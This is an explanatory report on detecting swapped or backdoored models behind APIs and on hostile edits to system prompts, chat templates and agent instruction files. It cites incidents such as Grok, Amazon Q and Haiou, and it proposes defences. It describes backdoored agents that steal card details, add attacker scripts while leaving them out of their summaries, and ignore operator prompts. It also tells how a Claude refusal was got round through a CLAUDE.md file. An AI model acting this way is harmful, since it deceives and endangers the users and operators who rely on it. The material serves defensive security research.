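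A different temperature or an added prompt tends to shift the scores of all the answers together, while occasionally substituting another model adds a few very odd answers. The program therefore finds the temperature that brings the combined score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if there are more of them than the claimed model would produce under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

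In a batch of 200 answers, the test allows between five and eight such outliers, depending on the model and the type of request. If scores from the genuine model followed a bell curve, a batch would contain about 0.3 outliers on average. The limit is higher because the test has to allow for ordinary differences in how companies run the same model.

On 26 ordinary endpoints that Mei and colleagues assumed were serving the advertised model, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Close relatives of the advertised model were the hardest to detect. When the previous version of Qwen replaced the new one, the test detected it 33% of the time on short answers. When that previous version came from its developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time on long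 answers, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

The fourth method, also from October 2026, requires the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the short reasoning summaries that some models display with their answers. Before the service launches, an auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count the words in a summary to check whether it fits the claimed model.

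At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions across three kinds of task. The main tests used four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average detection rate to 79%. A provider that trained a substitute to imitate the genuine summaries fooled the auditor up to 62.9% of the time, depending on the models involved.

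| Method | What the tester needs | Requests to the service | Reported error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (2024) | Answers from a trusted copy, or earlier answers from the same service | About 250 | 5% false alarms; median power 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models |
| Rank-based uniformity test (2025) | The claimed model's weights | 100, plus 100 local answers per prompt | 5% false alarms; average power 39–64% against four-bit copies and 5–13% against eight-bit copies |
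| Single-token fingerprints (July 2026) | A trusted deployment, but no weights | About 120, or about 600 for the full set | 10.6% errors of each kind, or 7.3% with the full set |
| API-TAIL (October 2026) | The claimed model's weights | 200 | At most 6.9% false alarms on ordinary endpoints; power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings with 10% substitution |
| Reasoning summaries (October 2026) | The provider's cooperation and access to the model before launch | One summary per decision | 1% false alarms; average detection 97.5–100% |

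The error rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Mei and colleagues compared three of the methods directly. After they adjusted the MMD test and the rank-based test to tolerate the same legitimate configurations as API-TAIL, neither test had any power to detect 10% substitution. But they were comparing their own method with their adaptations of other people's, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

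The MMD formula helps explain why the older test struggles. If a substitute model answers a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the queries, the gap between P and Q is multiplied by ρ, and the MMD, a squared distance, is multiplied by ρ². With 10% substitution, the test has to detect a signal 1% as large as complete replacement would give.

### From cheap substitutes to malicious ones

Suppose a replacement model answers a random 5% of requests. The chance that 60 answers include at least one from the replacement is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. On average, three of the 60 will come from it.

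Recognising the replacement's answers is much harder than collecting them. If the replacement gives 5% of the answers, a batch of 200 will almost certainly include some of them, about ten on average. At that rate, API-TAIL detected the substitution only 9% of the time when the previous version of Qwen gave short answers in place of the new one. It detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from a different company, 76% of the time on the same requests. An attacker's edited copy of the legitimate model resembles the original more closely than an older release does.

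A provider that swaps in a cheaper model to save money also has to do so fairly often, which makes the swap easier to detect. Replacing the model for one request in a million would save almost nothing, so the tests concentrate on substitution rates of a few per cent and above. A saboteur, however, may target only one customer. If the replacement answers only that customer's requests, an auditor with a different account will receive genuine answers however many prompts they send.

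Bruckner argues that imitating the claimed model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions well would amount to running that model, so a provider would save little or nothing by doing it. This is a good argument against cheaper substitutes, but a backdoored copy is nearly identical to the claimed model, so the attacker loses nothing by matching its ordinary answers.

Customers of closed models have no weights to compare with, so Bruckner suggests using the developer's own service as the reference. That would help catch a reseller who has swapped the model, but if someone has swapped the weights at the developer itself, the reference is compromised too.

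The customer can instead compare today's answers with ones they saved earlier, which Gao and colleagues also propose. This would work best for a version the developer has promised not to change, because otherwise an ordinary update would look the same as a swap. The saved answers must also date from before the swap.

A developer can run the same tests on its own service with fewer of these problems. It has the reference weights and knows which temperature, prompts and precision the service should use, so it can test against a much narrower null hypothesis. It could also send the requests from ordinary customer accounts to make them harder for an insider to recognise. Such a test might reveal a replacement in memory that a hash of the stored files would miss.

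The reasoning-summary method checks the summary, which a service may produce separately from the answer. Someone who replaced only the model that writes the answers could leave the summaries intact and still pass. A backdoored copy of the enrolled model might also pass, because it has the same structure and could load the auditor's add-on. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the separation between summary and answer, and note that full assurance would need something like attestation.

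These methods are more useful when the replacement behaves differently most of the time. This could happen in Forethought's scenario, where an attacker swaps in a model they have openly trained to be loyal, if the attacker didn't try to preserve the original's ordinary answers. The rank-based test's results suggest it could also happen with a model fine-tuned to be generally harmful.

### Replacements that wait for a trigger

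If the replacement differs from the original only when a rare trigger appears, these tests will probably miss it, as the benchmark tests described earlier would. A trigger that occurs in one prompt per million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 prompts, which is 50 times as many as API-TAIL normally uses.

In the 99% of audits where the trigger doesn't appear, the replacement's answers come from exactly the same distribution as the original model's, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag the replacement in 5% of those audits. Even if the test flagged every audit where the trigger did appear, it would flag the replacement only about 6% of the time overall, so the customer would learn almost nothing from the result.

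Sending more prompts helps only to a limited extent. A customer would need to send about three million to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. At the prices Mei and colleagues recorded, these would cost between about $100 and $2,300, which a large customer could afford. But only about three of the answers would come from the hidden behaviour, and a test that tolerates at least five outliers in every 200 answers would miss them. A program that checked each answer for something specific, such as an instruction to download a file, would be more likely to catch them, if the customer knew what to look for.

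The one-in-a-million figure also overstates the customer's chance of detecting a swap, because a made-up string or a future date may never come up in an audit.

These calculations assume that the replacement is otherwise identical, which a careless attacker may not achieve. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it on an unrelated task, continuing Wikipedia paragraphs. After one pass of fine-tuning over the data, their test detected the change more than half the time. A tester could therefore detect a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning from small changes in other outputs, without entering the trigger.

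An attacker can reduce these side effects. The refined Lazarus edits to a few neurons barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, and a test that has to tolerate different temperatures, penalties and levels of compression would probably miss a change that small. None of the five papers reports an experiment on a triggered backdoor among its main results, so nobody can yet say how often side effects would expose one. For now, a customer worried about a triggered backdoor has little reason to be reassured when a service passes such a test.

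## What can a changed system prompt make a model do?

An attacker who can't replace the weights may still be able to edit the system prompt. The edit requires no training, and the weights still match their reference copy.

### Authority and reach

A model has to learn in training whether the system prompt or the user's message takes priority. HiddenLayer's *Inside the Prompt* explains that developers train models on conversations in which a user tries to get around the system prompt, paired with replies that refuse or keep to the prompt. The model learns to follow the system prompt when the two conflict. Anyone who can edit the system prompt benefits from this training. *System Prompt Poisoning* reports that its attacks worked without a jailbreak, an input crafted to defeat a model's safety training.

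A changed system prompt also persists, because most language model interfaces keep no memory between requests, so the application resends the prompt each time. An injected message typically affects one conversation, but in a service with ten million conversations a day, a hostile system prompt left in place for half an hour affects about 208,000.

Restoring the approved prompt protects new conversations, but conversations already under way still contain answers given under the altered prompt, and these can influence later answers. *System Prompt Poisoning* describes an altered prompt containing false examples that give low mood scores to sentences about sunny days and Fridays. The attacker then sends a few messages linking chocolate and picnics to those subjects, and a later message about chocolate at a picnic also gets a low score.

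A hostile edit can take three forms:

- A plain hostile instruction, which anyone who reads the prompt can recognise.
- A disguised instruction, which looks innocent but changes the behaviour of an ordinary model.
- A trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. The text looks innocent and has no ill effect on a clean model.

Testers should be able to catch a plain instruction by reading the system prompt, and they may catch a disguised one by running the prompt on a trusted copy of the model. To catch a backdoor trigger by its effects, they have to run the prompt with the backdoored weights.

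### Plain instructions and misleading examples

*System Prompt Poisoning* (2025), by Jiawei Guo and Haipeng Cai of the University at Buffalo, was an early systematic study of hostile system prompts. Guo and Cai tested five models on five tasks, covering mathematics, coding, logic and language. They assumed the weights were intact, so the experiments did not involve a backdoor.

The simplest edits told the model to lower every score it gave or to judge sentences more negatively. Others added worked examples with wrong answers, which the model imitated. The least obvious edits used examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

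One such pair of examples compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. This gives the right answer for 9.7 and 9.8, because 8 is greater than 7. The same reasoning wrongly makes 7.18 larger than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A reviewer who checked only the answers in the prompt would find no errors.

The attacks worked on both ordinary and reasoning models, even when users asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the paper reports the effects as verbal ratings rather than percentages, so it is better evidence that the attacks are feasible than of how much damage they do.

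Its formal definition is also very broad. A prompt sᵖ counts as poisoned relative to the original sᵗ if there is some non-empty set X of user messages for which

f(sᵖ, x) ≠ f(sᵗ, x) for every x in X,

where f is the model's response. A legitimate edit that makes the assistant more polite would also satisfy this condition.

### Instructions disguised as ordinary text

Researchers had earlier studied hidden rules in customised chatbots, which people build by writing instructions for an existing model instead of training a new one. A rule might tell the chatbot to give a chosen answer whenever a message has a particular feature. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) describes a later version of this attack, which adds a malicious rule and a mixture of normal and poisoned examples to an otherwise normal prompt. The paper assumes that neither the business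 deploying the chatbot nor its users can see the prompt. If they could, they might well notice the rule.

In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) looked for malicious system prompts that wouldn't seem suspicious to someone reading them. Their program rewrites an ordinary prompt, then makes small changes such as substituting synonyms and adding typing errors. It keeps the changes that make the model get a chosen question wrong while preserving its other answers. An attacker needs to be able to query the model but doesn't need its weights. The search costs about $2 per target question.

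They tested each prompt on 100 new phrasings of the target question and 1,000 unrelated questions. The table compares the prompts' F1 scores with those of a handwritten prompt. F1 measures how closely the model's words match the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Target question, handwritten prompt | Target question, altered prompt | Other questions, handwritten prompt | Other questions, altered prompt |
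|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |

In one case, an altered system prompt made DeepSeek 7B say that the physicist Christian Doppler was German, when he was Austrian. The prompt read like a normal instruction. Automated filters for odd text and typing errors did not reliably catch such prompts, because genuine system prompts contain errors too.

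The abstract calls the loss of general ability minimal, which seems generous, since scores on the other questions fell by 6 to 18 points. An operator who ran the same 1,000 questions under the old and new prompts would probably notice even a 6-point drop, but one who looked only at the new prompt and a few answers could easily miss the decline.

These are small, old models, and the paper's commercial targets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, are also well behind current systems. In the experiment shown in the table, any wrong answer counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular false answer. Still, the results show that a disguised instruction can work without any change to the model's weights.

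### A trigger that only one model recognises

Suppose an insider has trained a backdoor into a company's coding assistant. The assistant leaves a security flaw in login code if its system prompt mentions a certain internal style guide. The insider then adds a mention of that guide to the prompt.

| | Approved prompt | Prompt that mentions the style guide |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean weights** | Normal code | Normal code |
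| **Backdoored weights** | Normal code | Flawed login code |

The team that reviews the weights tests them with the approved prompt, and the model writes normal code. The team that reviews prompts reads the new line, finds nothing wrong with a reference to a style guide, and tests it on last month's clean weights. The model writes normal code again. Both teams approve, and the company deploys the new weights with the new prompt, a combination neither team tested.

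Experiments support the bottom row of the table. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models trained to agree with a user's wrong suggestion whenever a short phrase is present. When this backdoor works, the model agrees nearly every time the phrase appears. The models still answer about 88% of questions correctly when the phrase is absent, as they did before the backdoor was added.

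The company should therefore test the exact weights and system prompt it is about to deploy together. This is much easier than searching for an unknown trigger, because a trigger in the system prompt is present in every test conversation. If 2% of coding requests involve login code, a random sample of 150 coding requests has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one that does. Testers who deliberately choose login requests would need far fewer.

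Testers also have to recognise the flaw. Running the same requests with the previous approved prompt would help, since a line about a style guide shouldn't make login code less secure. If the flaws appear only with the new line, and the line has no such effect on clean weights, they have strong evidence of a backdoor and have found its trigger.

A test result applies only to the pair of weights and system prompt that was tested. A company with five sets of weights and 40 prompts has 200 possible pairs, but it needs to test only those it uses. It needs a new test whenever the weights or the prompt change, which could be a burden for a business that edits its prompt every day. A short automated test for each edit and a longer one for each release might be a reasonable compromise.

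An attacker could add the trigger to the system prompt after a test and remove it before the next one. They could also split the trigger between the system prompt and a user's message, so that the model would behave normally until the right message arrived. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that earlier research has used triggers made of smaller strings spread across a conversation.

Comparing each component with its reference copy would reveal either change without testing the model's behaviour. The pair test matters most when one of the reference copies is compromised, for example because an insider got the backdoored weights approved.

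### When the weights override the prompt

A backdoor can also make a model ignore a good system prompt. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, called SHIP. In its scenario, a dishonest company releases a backdoored base model, and another business, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes the model and adds a system prompt. A user who has obtained the trigger can then make the model disregard that prompt.

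One of their examples is a tutor whose system prompt restricts it to mathematics. The tutor normally declines to explain how to start a vegetable garden, but it gives gardening advice when the question contains the trigger. The researchers also tested prompts that set ethical limits, which would matter more in practice.

The trigger is several words that must appear in order, though other words can come between them. Across eight models, the attack succeeded 93.71% of the time on average. The models gave normal answers to 98.14% of messages without a trigger.

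Getting a model to respond only to the exact sequence took extra training. In one experiment without that training, incomplete or wrongly ordered triggers still worked 87.27% of the time. Training the model on examples of both mistakes reduced the rate to zero. The extra training would therefore make a trigger much harder to find by accident. Finding it by trial and error would be very hard, since there are 10¹⁶ ways to choose a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Yan and colleagues also report that existing defences never detected some triggers made of common words.

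SHIP is an attack on the weights, so comparing the system prompt with its approved copy would show no change. Investigators would need to examine the weights and the user's messages. For the same reason, an operator can't rely on a strict system prompt to contain a model from an untrusted source.

Few of these experiments place any part of a trigger in the system prompt:

| Study | Weights | Contents of the system prompt | What activates the behaviour |
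|---|---|---|---|
| *System Prompt Poisoning* | Clean | Hostile instructions or misleading examples | The prompt itself, or a message resembling its examples |
| Pham and Le | Clean | A disguised instruction | The target question |
| Yan and colleagues | Backdoored | An ordinary prompt | Words in the user's message |
| Huang and colleagues (2023), as described by Yan and colleagues | Backdoored | Part of the trigger | All parts of the trigger together |

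The attack by Huang and colleagues comes closest to the style-guide example, but only part of its trigger is in the system prompt. Putting the whole trigger for backdoored weights there is a straightforward extension of these results. It would very likely work, since the model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence. But none of the four studies measures how often reviewers would miss such a trigger.

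### Chat templates

An attacker can also change what the model receives by editing the chat template, the small program that assembles the model's input. GGUF models store this template in the same file as the weights. The attacker can add a hidden instruction that the template includes only when the user's message contains a particular phrase.

When the phrase appears, the template places the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's own system prompt. The operator's stored prompt doesn't change, and a filter that checks the user's message doesn't catch the instruction because the template adds it separately. Without the phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

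*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* tested this with a two-by-two design like the one above, except that the weights were always clean. The researchers gave 18 open models factual questions with a clean or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with a clean template and no trigger. Adding only the phrase or only the altered template changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, it fell to 14.8%.

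The wrong answers were plausible enough that they could mislead a reader who didn't already know the right ones. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model said a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

The researchers also tested two working agents. A shopping agent with an altered template sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached the checkout. A coding agent built a clean web application in each of five trials. When the developer then asked it to prepare the application for release, the agent added a link to the attacker's script and did not mention it in its summary.

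Results on two standard sets of agent tasks were less consistent. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the hidden instruction succeeded in 60.9% of triggered runs with Mistral-8B and 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. In every run where the attack succeeded against Qwen, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction before the model acted on it. An operator who kept and searched that reasoning could have found the attack, at least with this model.

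The abstract's claim that the attack got past every defence tested is slightly too strong. On the other benchmark, a warning against injected instructions cut Mistral's attack rate from 83.0% to 36.2%. But the warning also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks, which makes it impractical as a defence.

Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, had already found the problem in 2025. TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face* reports that in June of that year the company notified Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers. According to the 2026 paper, altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans. Those scans look mainly for unsafe code, while the altered template uses only ordinary template commands.

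There is also weak evidence that malicious templates are in circulation. An anonymous web page claims that a scanner called *Canary* found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models on Hugging Face, about one in 7,700, with no false positives. The claim is unconfirmed, and some of the files could be researchers' own demonstrations.

An operator can check for this kind of change by comparing the template with the one the original developer released. The comparison has to use the template inside the downloaded file, because a repository can display a clean template online while the file contains a poisoned one, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. As with any compressed copy, a hash of the whole file helps only if the operator has a trusted hash to compare it with.

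In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, few enough to check by hand. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours. Hugging Face could then mark the approved ones and send any new template for review.

An operator can also check a template while the model is in use. A separate program could apply the approved template to each conversation and compare the result with the text the model received. The two would match until the trigger appeared, and the first mismatch would expose the hidden instruction and the message that activated it. This would work only if the text were recorded after the template in use had run. Many applications log only the messages they send, which would look normal.

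### Could a prompt contain a secret loyalty?

The experiments so far produced wrong answers, stolen data and ignored restrictions. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee considered a more ambitious edit, a clause that makes the model loyal to a particular person or group. He rated the plausibility of this as low if the clause is in plain text and high if it is hidden. Both ratings, from October 2025, are his own judgement rather than experimental results.

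He argues against a plain clause because the attacker would have to overwrite the prompt used by all the company's deployed models, let only allies see it, and stop users from extracting it. This is convincing when the target is a large developer and the loyalty has to stay secret for months, but less so when the attacker needs only a few hours or the target is a small business where nobody rereads the prompt after launch.

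Banerjee thought the clause could be hidden with steganography, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text. Colleagues could then read the whole prompt without noticing it. But the model has to recognise the hidden message, so he concluded that the attacker would need to fine-tune a model to do so and then deploy it.

That makes the high rating hard to accept for the whole attack, given his doubts about replacing the stored weights. To use a hidden clause, the attacker must get a special model deployed, by replacing the weights or some other way, and also edit the prompt. The rating makes more sense as a judgement about how long the clause would stay hidden once the model and the edited prompt were in place.

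An attacker who can deploy their own weights could also build the loyalty into them and leave the prompt unchanged. The main advantage of using the prompt is that the attacker can turn the loyalty on after the safety tests and off again before an audit.

Pham and Le's results weaken one step in Banerjee's argument, since their disguised prompts worked without fine-tuning. But making a model get one question wrong falls far short of making it serve someone's interests in situations the attacker did not foresee. A more capable model might be able to decode a longer hidden message without special training, which would make the attack easier, but these experiments did not test that.

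Banerjee also pointed out practical problems for the attacker. A company may use different prompts for different products, and each prompt would need its own clause. Other employees also edit those prompts, and one who rewrote an awkward sentence could unknowingly delete the hidden message.

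## How have unauthorised prompt changes come to light, and what would catch them sooner?

Most of the prompt attacks described so far come from experiments or speculation. The unauthorised changes people have made to working products were cruder and often written in plain language. According to public accounts, outsiders noticed most of them.

### Grok, February and May 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, an instruction briefly made Grok ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee and said xAI removed the instruction as soon as users began pointing it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

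Whatever xAI changed after that did not prevent a second incident. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the reply bot's prompt to make it give "a specific response on a political topic", in the words of a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its public replies, so anyone on X could see that something was wrong.

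xAI did not name the person responsible. It did say that they had got round its existing review process for prompt changes, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports. The statement gives the time of the edit but not of its removal. xAI wrote the next day about something that had happened "yesterday", so the edit probably lasted hours.

The company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts and a log of changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also promised to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

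xAI did publish the prompts, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms. Outsiders can't check the promises about review and monitoring, which concern the company's internal work. The later reversal in that article's title is not evidence that anyone evaded the new review, because reviewers can approve a bad prompt. But it does show that xAI's measures did not keep bad prompts away from users.

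### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can install as an editor extension. In July 2025, an outsider got a hostile prompt into the official 1.84.0 release of the extension. The added code passed the prompt to Amazon's command-line agent, with instructions to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). The prompt described this as "cleaning" the system, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

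The attacker had used an access token with overly broad permissions. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the token let them add code to the extension's public repository, and that the next release automatically included it. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that someone claiming responsibility said they had submitted a change on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter".

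Amazon released the compromised version on 17 July and publicly acknowledged the problem on 23 July. In an earlier wording of its bulletin, AWS said that security researchers had reported the problem and described an "attempted" modification that had not affected any end users. In the revised bulletin, AWS admits that the company distributed the malicious code, but says a syntax error stopped it from running.

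Amazon replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. The attacker had succeeded in changing the product, but the hostile prompt never took effect. The prompt was an addition, so the assistant's own system prompt may have been untouched.

A user who compared their copy with Amazon's official file would have found an exact match, because the official file contained the hostile prompt. Amazon later published the hash of version 1.84.0, which lets customers search for copies they should delete.

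### McKinsey's Lilli, 2026

Lilli is an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security company CodeWall describes how its AI agent gained read and write access to Lilli's main database on 28 February 2026 without a login. The agent exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider's input run as a database command.

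Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as its users' chats. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command. CodeWall says it tested only to verify the flaws and does not claim to have changed any prompts, so this was an exposure rather than a completed swap.

Lilli had been in use for more than two years, though CodeWall does not say how long the flaw had existed. CodeWall reported it on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day. McKinsey also took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the platform's technical documentation.

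D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* reports McKinsey's statement that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. That finding concerns confidentiality, so it doesn't settle whether anyone had altered a prompt before CodeWall arrived. D'Angelo, who co-founded the AI testing company Promptfoo, also points out that CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs it used, which makes its account harder to verify. CodeWall sells this kind of testing.

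### Haiou, 2026

Haiou, a free package for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, is mainly a jailbreak, but it also rewrites the global instructions that Codex trusts. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, explains that Codex then responds to ordinary greetings with an advertisement for a gateway, a service that passes users' requests to AI models. Researchers at Check Point, the security company where Drimel works, discovered the behaviour.

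Users installed Haiou themselves, so the package's author didn't have to break into anyone's computer. The users may have wanted the jailbreak, but advertising was hidden in the same package. The change was complete on any machine where the installation succeeded.

Haiou had been public since 10 July 2026, almost four months before Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) appeared on 3 November. By then about 400 GitHub users had starred the package and 77 had made their own copies, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026). Those numbers show some interest, but not how many times the package was installed.

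Check Point discovered the advertising while examining how the jailbreak changed Codex. It found no theft of company data and no evidence that the gateway is malicious. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Code detected the injected instruction and did not follow it. El Comercio's *‘Prompt Adware’, la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial* reports that Check Point has since advised companies to monitor changes to their agents' global instructions.

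### Files that agents load at start-up

Many coding agents read instruction files when they start work. Codex reads AGENTS.md in folders it trusts, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain how a project works, and the agents treat the contents as trusted instructions. Anyone who can write to the file therefore has much of the power of someone who can edit a system prompt.

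One attack on Mexican government agencies shows how long such instructions can last. Claude at first refused to take part, so the attacker put penetration-testing instructions in CLAUDE.md, and every later session loaded them. The agents then ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, which summarises a Check Point report. The attacker was using their own agent, so this wasn't a swap, but a CLAUDE.md file could redirect someone else's agent in the same way.

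In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported a hostile AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it was written to make Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the installation. Nobody knows how the file got there, though a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval.

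The company then tested the file, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex also changed its settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions on other projects. Deleting the original file would not undo that change.

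Forever's researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which followed it about half the time. The file redirected the agent's requests to a server the researchers controlled and exposed the user's login token. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* explains that the agents are working as designed in both cases, so there is no single bug to patch.

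A hostile instruction file can also appear after the agent has started. Researchers at NVIDIA showed that a compromised software library could write a new AGENTS.md while Codex was working. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of Codex's summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond that of the compromised library. That is a reasonable judgement about damage, since a malicious library can already do a lot of harm. But the delay would appear among the agent's own edits, so an investigator might blame the agent and leave the library in place.

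### Which controls fit which case?

Outsiders are prominent in these cases partly because a company has little reason to announce a bad edit that its own alert caught within a minute. The cases therefore show which controls failed or were missing, but not how often such controls work.

| Case | Status | Known duration | Control most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Completed | Brief | Server rejects unapproved prompts |
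| Grok, May 2025 | Completed | Probably less than a day | Server rejects unapproved prompts |
| Amazon Q | Released, but failed to run | Six days until public acknowledgement | Human review of every change in a release |
| Lilli | Exposure only | Two days from discovery to fix | Application can read prompts but not edit them |
| Haiou | Completed on users' machines | Public for almost four months | Alert when global instructions change |
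| AGENTS.md in Downloads | File planted, installation blocked | Unknown | Agent loads only approved instruction files |

The last column is a judgement based on how each change was made. None of the companies has publicly tested these controls against a replay of its own incident.

### Review, signatures and storage

A version history records a prompt's text at any time, who changed it and who approved the change. It makes an edit easy to reverse and gives investigators a starting point. But xAI already had a review process in May 2025, and someone bypassed it. Review can't stop someone who skips it if the server will load any text it finds in the expected location.

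Signing can prevent the server from loading prompts that reviewers haven't approved. Once the reviewers approve a prompt, a separate service signs it with a key that the prompt's editors can't use. The server checks the signature before loading the prompt and rejects any text without a valid one. If an employee edited the live copy directly, the change would cause an error and an alert, and the server would keep using the last approved version.

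The signature should cover the prompt's version number and the product it belongs to. The version number lets servers reject old approved prompts. If the signature didn't cover the product, an attacker could move a permissive prompt from an internal tool to a public chatbot, and the signature would still be valid.

Companies also need a quick way to deal with emergencies. If a prompt starts producing offensive answers and the normal review takes a day, staff will want a way to bypass the review, and an attacker could use the same bypass. A safer arrangement would let one person on duty restore the previous signed prompt immediately, but require a second person to approve any new text.

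Signing would not have helped Amazon if the release process had signed whatever was in the repository. Someone would have needed to read the changes since the previous release before the new one went out. The hostile prompt contained instructions in fairly plain language to delete files and cloud resources, so a reviewer who read it would very probably have stopped the release.

CodeWall's account of Lilli suggests a simpler precaution, which is to keep system prompts in a separate store that the chat application's account can't edit. The application needs to write users' messages to a database, but it only needs to read its system prompts. An SQL injection through the application's account might then reveal the prompts but couldn't rewrite them. The deployment system would make approved edits with its own credentials.

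A database can record every write, including who made it and what text it replaced, so CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too sweeping. The records have to be stored where an attacker who can change the prompt can't edit them, which is another reason to keep prompts apart from ordinary application data.

### Alerts and regression tests

A monitoring program can catch a change that gets past the server's own check. It could fetch the live prompt every minute and raise an alert if its hash differs from the approved prompt's hash. At ten million conversations a day, about 6,900 would start between checks.

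As with weights, the monitor should take its approved hashes from the signed release record. It also has to check the prompt each server has loaded, as well as the stored copy.

The same kind of alert works for coding agents. A company can keep a list of approved instruction files and their hashes, and have the agent's software check each file when it loads. Checking only when developers submit code would miss the file in NVIDIA's demonstration, which did not exist until the agent was running. Backslash Security, a software security company, recommends auditing instruction files as strictly as executable code.

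In a regression test, the company asks the model a fixed set of questions after each prompt edit and compares the answers with those from the previous version. If the edit affects one answer in ten, about 29 randomly chosen questions give a 95% chance of including an affected answer. If it affects one in a thousand, the company needs about 3,000 questions for the same chance.

These tests would have caught some of the cases. Typing "hello" would have exposed Haiou's advertising, and many sets of everyday questions would have revealed Grok's repeated references to South Africa. The February edit was narrower, so testers would have had to ask about misinformation involving Musk or Trump.

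The same tests would probably have found nothing wrong with Amazon Q, because the syntax error kept the hostile prompt from running and the assistant would have seemed normal. If the attacker had corrected the error in a later release, the change would have been only a small repair to code already in the product. Reviewing the text as well as testing the behaviour would help catch hostile prompts that have not yet run.

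A company should also run the tests on a schedule, because an employee who bypasses the release process won't trigger any tests linked to it. Without scheduled tests, a changed prompt could stay in place until the next legitimate edit.

### When every request has a different prompt

Many applications assemble the system prompt separately for each request. A bank might use this template:

"You are a support assistant. Today is [date]. The customer has a [type] account."

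The finished prompt differs between customers with different accounts and changes from day to day, so it has no single approved hash. An alert that compared it with the previous day's prompt would go off constantly.

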